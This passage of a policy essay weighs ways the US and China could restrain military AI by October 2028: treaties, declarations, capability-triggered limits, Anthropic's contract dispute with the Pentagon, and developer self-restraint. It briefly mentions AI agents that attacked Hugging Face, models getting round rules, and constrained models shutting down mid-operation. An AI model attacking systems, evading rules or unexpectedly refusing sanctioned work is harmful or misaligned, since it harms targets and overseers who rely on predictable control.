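Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints within about five years but did not draft any. They proposed a series of steps that would start in Washington and end with an international agency. By December 2026, with 22 months left, governments had taken few of those steps.

### The 2023 programme and what became of it

Kissinger and Allison asked the president and Congress to set up a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including a rule that companies test each new model for extreme risks before releasing it. The two men also proposed that Biden and Xi meet, then appoint American and Chinese AI scientists to an advisory group to inform their next discussions. Countries with advanced AI programmes would then hold formal negotiations and eventually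 set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National commission | No sign of one |
| Mandatory testing before release | No federal requirement |
| Leaders' meeting | Several since November 2023 |
| Joint scientific advisory group | Unofficial dialogues only |
| Formal negotiations between the leading AI powers | None |
| International agency | An idea with prominent supporters |

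They took as their model the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. It is an odd model for a body meant to restrain AI, because by their own account the commission's 2021 recommendations gave impetus to the AI programmes of the American military and intelligence agencies.

The United States briefly had something like the safeguards. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report very large training runs and their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Goldstein wrote in early 2026 that the country had no federal standards for reporting on AI safety, and he expected the deadlock to last for years.

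The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does some of what the advisory group would have done, but the presidents did not set it up. Goldstein notes that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have cited the IAEA as an example for the proposed AI agency. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect 43 months later. At the same pace, the statute of an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would take effect in August 2030.

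Kissinger and Allison wanted a national discussion before an international one. The presidents have met, but the national discussion has stalled, so no federal standard requires American companies to report the incidents that the new channel with Beijing is meant to handle.

### Six kinds of instrument

A treaty is only one way the two governments could limit military AI. The times in this table are estimates based on the precedents described here and earlier.

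| Instrument | What it can limit | Who must consent | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rule | A state's own forces and companies | The president, or Congress for a law | Days for an order, perhaps a year or more for a law |
| Parallel declarations | Anything the two leaders control | Two leaders | Days to months |
| Incident agreement | Dangerous acts towards the other side's forces | Two governments, usually without ratification | About half a year |
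| Treaty on a single use | One use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Both governments and two-thirds of the US senators voting | About one and a half to four years |
| Agreement triggered by a capability | Whatever the parties choose, once AI can do a stated thing | The same as for a declaration or a treaty | Whenever AI reaches the capability |
| Limit on development | The size or kind of system anyone may train | Both governments and, in practice, AI companies and the countries that make chips | Probably five years or more |

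A national rule is the quickest restraint to adopt, but a rival has little reason to rely on it. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes part of the difficulty in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of the same name. National security agencies work in secret, and they are adopting AI systems whose reasoning even the designers cannot follow. If Congress has trouble telling whether an agency is obeying a rule, the Chinese government will find it even harder.

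Governments can use parallel declarations to restrain even long-established weapons without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from bases abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two declarations covered thousands of weapons that had been in service for decades. But both leaders had an urgent reason to act, because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and Washington later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises.

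Incident agreements are almost as quick. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed about seven months after the first talks and took effect the same day.

A treaty on a single use takes longer but binds later presidents more firmly. The history of nuclear testing supports trying the narrow version first. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive test ban differed by a single number. The two countries reached a treaty that summer by leaving out underground tests. But both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and with less fallout to worry about, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban.

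### Agreements among allies

Deeks, who was a legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021–22, doubts that the more ambitious of these instruments are achievable. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), she expects rules for AI in national security to develop as rules for hostile cyber operations have, mostly inside each country and among close allies. She expects small groups of like-minded states to build tools that fit their own values, and to use espionage, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions to slow adversaries they think are misusing such tools. She thinks global agreement will be very difficult unless an international crisis forces it.

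She gives her reasons in a shorter piece, *Year Ahead* (2023). The threat from military AI seems less tangible than the threat from nuclear weapons. Unlike the two nuclear superpowers, the leading AI states also see themselves as being in different positions from one another, and they keep their AI tools secret.

The record since then mostly supports her. Allies can agree more easily because they already share intelligence and do not fear attack from one another. They could, for example, adopt a common standard for checking intelligence reports written with a chatbot's help. But a rule among American allies would not restrain China, and covert action against Chinese AI could make a crisis between the United States and China more likely. The Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions is an exception to her forecast, since two rivals agreed on it without a crisis. Small groups therefore look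 best for rules on intelligence and targeting, while keeping AI out of launch decisions requires agreement between the rivals themselves.

### Anticipatory arms control

Shaw and colleagues would involve AI companies much earlier. They define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are "already militarized or difficult to restrict". A company can create such a form of AI by releasing a model, often before regulators understand what it can do. Shaw and colleagues therefore want a standing forum in which developers, governments and weapons experts agree on standards while the choices are still open.

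The organisers held the first meeting in April 2026 at Pacific Grove, California, with more than 100 participants. They later published seven principles for AI in nuclear and biological security. One would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, another would require developers to help foresee risks, and a third would rule out AI that enables attacks on nuclear or biological facilities.

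They are mainly concerned with dangers that fall between human extinction and a terrorist building a bomb in a cave. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or convince leaders in a crisis that they had a brief advantage and should use it.

Shaw and colleagues chose the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove for its history. Biologists met there in February 1975 to discuss the risks of splicing genes from different organisms. They had already paused some experiments, and sixteen months after the meeting the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded. This was faster than almost any arms control agreement. However, the institutes could enforce their rules by withholding grants, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers, including armed forces. Shaw and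 colleagues admit that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

Several leading AI companies and several states reportedly support continuing the process. The next conference is planned for April 2027, eighteen months before October 2028. That is enough time to write standards that companies could adopt voluntarily, but a treaty based on them would probably come too late.

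### Terms of use in defence contracts

A developer can restrict military use of its models by contract, without diplomacy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main test of this so far. The Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it said AI was not yet reliable enough. The talks collapsed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

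The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law behind the first designation covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers sabotage by "any person", so the appeals court did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

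The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The appeals court still thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

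The government's objections to a company setting the limit have some force. The judges in the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and a commander needs to know beforehand what the software will refuse to do. Nobody elected Anthropic to make military policy. These objections would not apply to the same limit in a Pentagon rule, which could bind every supplier and which commanders would know in advance. By Bessent's account, Trump agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, which overlaps with one of the two uses that Anthropic refused.

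The two sides also describe the terms differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That would restrict much more than the two uses in the court case, and an army would find it harder to work around.

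The contract terms have done little to restrain the Pentagon, which turned to other suppliers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other developers will have noticed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated needs.

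### Developers acting together

The Pentagon would have had fewer alternatives if all the leading developers had insisted on the same terms. Goldstein wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to adopt common tests and reporting requirements, and to jointly fund an independent centre for AI security research. He calls the idea a long shot. The companies are competitors, American competition law may limit what they can agree on, and a pact between them would leave out Chinese developers.

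Companies already do some work that governments used to do. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, cites a job advertisement in which Anthropic sought a policy manager for "Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives". This manager helps decide what information about nerve agents users may get from a model, but does not answer to the inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention.

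In September Amodei and other industry leaders went further and asked for AI itself to advance more slowly. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control.

These calls matter because the people making them can act without a treaty. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra faster than governments could have negotiated a halt. But a company that holds back one model can release the next when a competitor pulls ahead. Developers could probably do more to speed up an international agreement by helping to write it. They already know which tests work, what an incident looks like and how a model can get round a rule, which negotiators would otherwise spend months learning.

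### Limits that wait for a capability

Governments could also agree now on a limit that takes effect only once AI has a specified capability. They might find this easier to sign because it would not restrict them immediately, and none of them could be sure who would reach the capability first.

Naval treaties have used triggers before, though to loosen a limit. The London treaty of 1936 restricted battleship guns to 14 inches, but let the limit rise to 16 if any of the powers that had signed the Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. The trigger worked because everyone could see that Japan had not accepted.

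An AI capability is much harder to see. Suppose the United States and China agreed to require a person's approval for anything their military AI agents do outside their own networks. The rule would take effect once an agent could break into a well-defended network unaided in half of its attempts. The first country to build such an agent would then have to tell its rival that it had a powerful new cyber weapon, which would give it a strong reason to keep quiet.

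The test could also stop working. METR's tasks no longer give reliable results above 16 hours, so if negotiators had chosen a 40-hour task as their trigger, nobody could now tell whether AI had reached it. "Setting its own objectives" would be an even worse trigger, because researchers disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals of their own.

Two changes would help. The parties could base the trigger on models that companies have released, which independent testers in either country can examine. Secret military models might be ahead of these, but perhaps not far ahead if armed forces keep buying commercial ones. The parties could also reverse the default, so that the limit took effect on 1 January 2028 unless both governments certified that no such agent existed. A government that wanted to delay the limit would then have to lie in writing, whereas under the original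 version it could say nothing.

### Counting back from October 2028

The table works backwards from October 2028 for two possible treaties between the United States and China. One would ban giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The other would limit AI development, for example by capping the size of training runs.

| Stage | Ban on AI launch authority | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
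| Ratification | 10 months, so sign by December 2027 | 15 months, so sign by July 2027 |
| Talks | 6 months, so open by June 2027 | 33 months, so open by October 2024 |
| Definition | 3 months, so start by March 2027 | 12 months, so start by October 2023 |
| Verification | Declarations, drafted during the talks | 60 months alongside the other stages, so start by October 2023 |

The estimate for the narrow ban uses two fast precedents, the hotline for the talks and New START for ratification. The estimate for the limit on development uses the median times from the eleven agreements listed earlier and the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for building a verification system. The times for definition are guesses.

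Governments could negotiate the narrow ban in time, with about three months to spare. They could have negotiated the limit on development in time only if they had begun in the month Kissinger and Allison published their essay.

The table assumes a fast negotiation for the narrow ban and an ordinary one for a limit on development, and a sceptic could fairly object to that. At the median pace, the narrow ban would take 51 months, and talks should have started in July 2024. But it is reasonable to expect a faster pace, because only two governments would have to agree, both accepted the principle in Lima, and they would gain so little from a violation that they could do without inspections. None of these reasons applies to a limit on development. Even if defining the limit took six months, everything else went at New START's pace and there was no wait for verification, it would take 27 months,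 and the last date to start was July 2026.

The US election calendar tightens the schedule. October 2028 falls just before a presidential election, and in 1968, also an election year, the Senate left its vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the next Congress. If senators had to vote by the end of July 2028, the two governments would need to begin defining terms around New Year 2027.

Trump and Xi could avoid this by signing an agreement that does not need ratification. Definition and talks would then take nine months, so they could begin as late as January 2028. A later president could drop such an agreement more easily than a ratified treaty, but it would be in place by the deadline.

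All these schedules depend on both leaders wanting an agreement when the work begins. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a limit on development by October 2028 would require him to change his mind about slowing down. In the Financial Times, Manuel granted that critics who say China and Russia will never accept ambitious controls on military AI are probably right "in the short run", which would include a period of twenty-two months.

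The narrow ban also doesn't cover the use of AI in early warning or in advising leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls human control of launches necessary but "woefully insufficient".

### Rules that turn out to be wrong

An early agreement may limit the wrong thing, as the 1899 declaration on gas projectiles did. Kissinger and Allison expected this and wrote that early choices would be "subject to repeated revision". They did not explain how two rivals would revise a rule once one of them wanted to keep it unchanged.

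The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon and lists particular chemicals for inspectors to watch. Members can change the lists without renegotiating the treaty. After assassins used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added that family of chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. An AI agreement could likewise state its purpose in the main text and put technical thresholds in an annex that experts update.

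An expiry date is a cruder remedy. It makes signing less risky, because a government that regrets its choice is bound for only a few years. But it also gives the side that gains from delay a date on which it can walk away. The declaration on balloons, for example, lapsed just as aircraft were becoming useful.

Review conferences that decide by consensus may fail to update anything. Shaw and colleagues report that at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft, but members still could not agree on a final document.

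The two treaties in the schedule would need different arrangements. A cap on training would have to keep falling, so the parties would need to agree on a new number perhaps every year, and the cap should expire if they cannot. A rule that a person must decide on any nuclear launch could be permanent, because it contains no number and better AI would not make it obsolete. The governments could review it after two years and consider extending it to early warning and advice to leaders.
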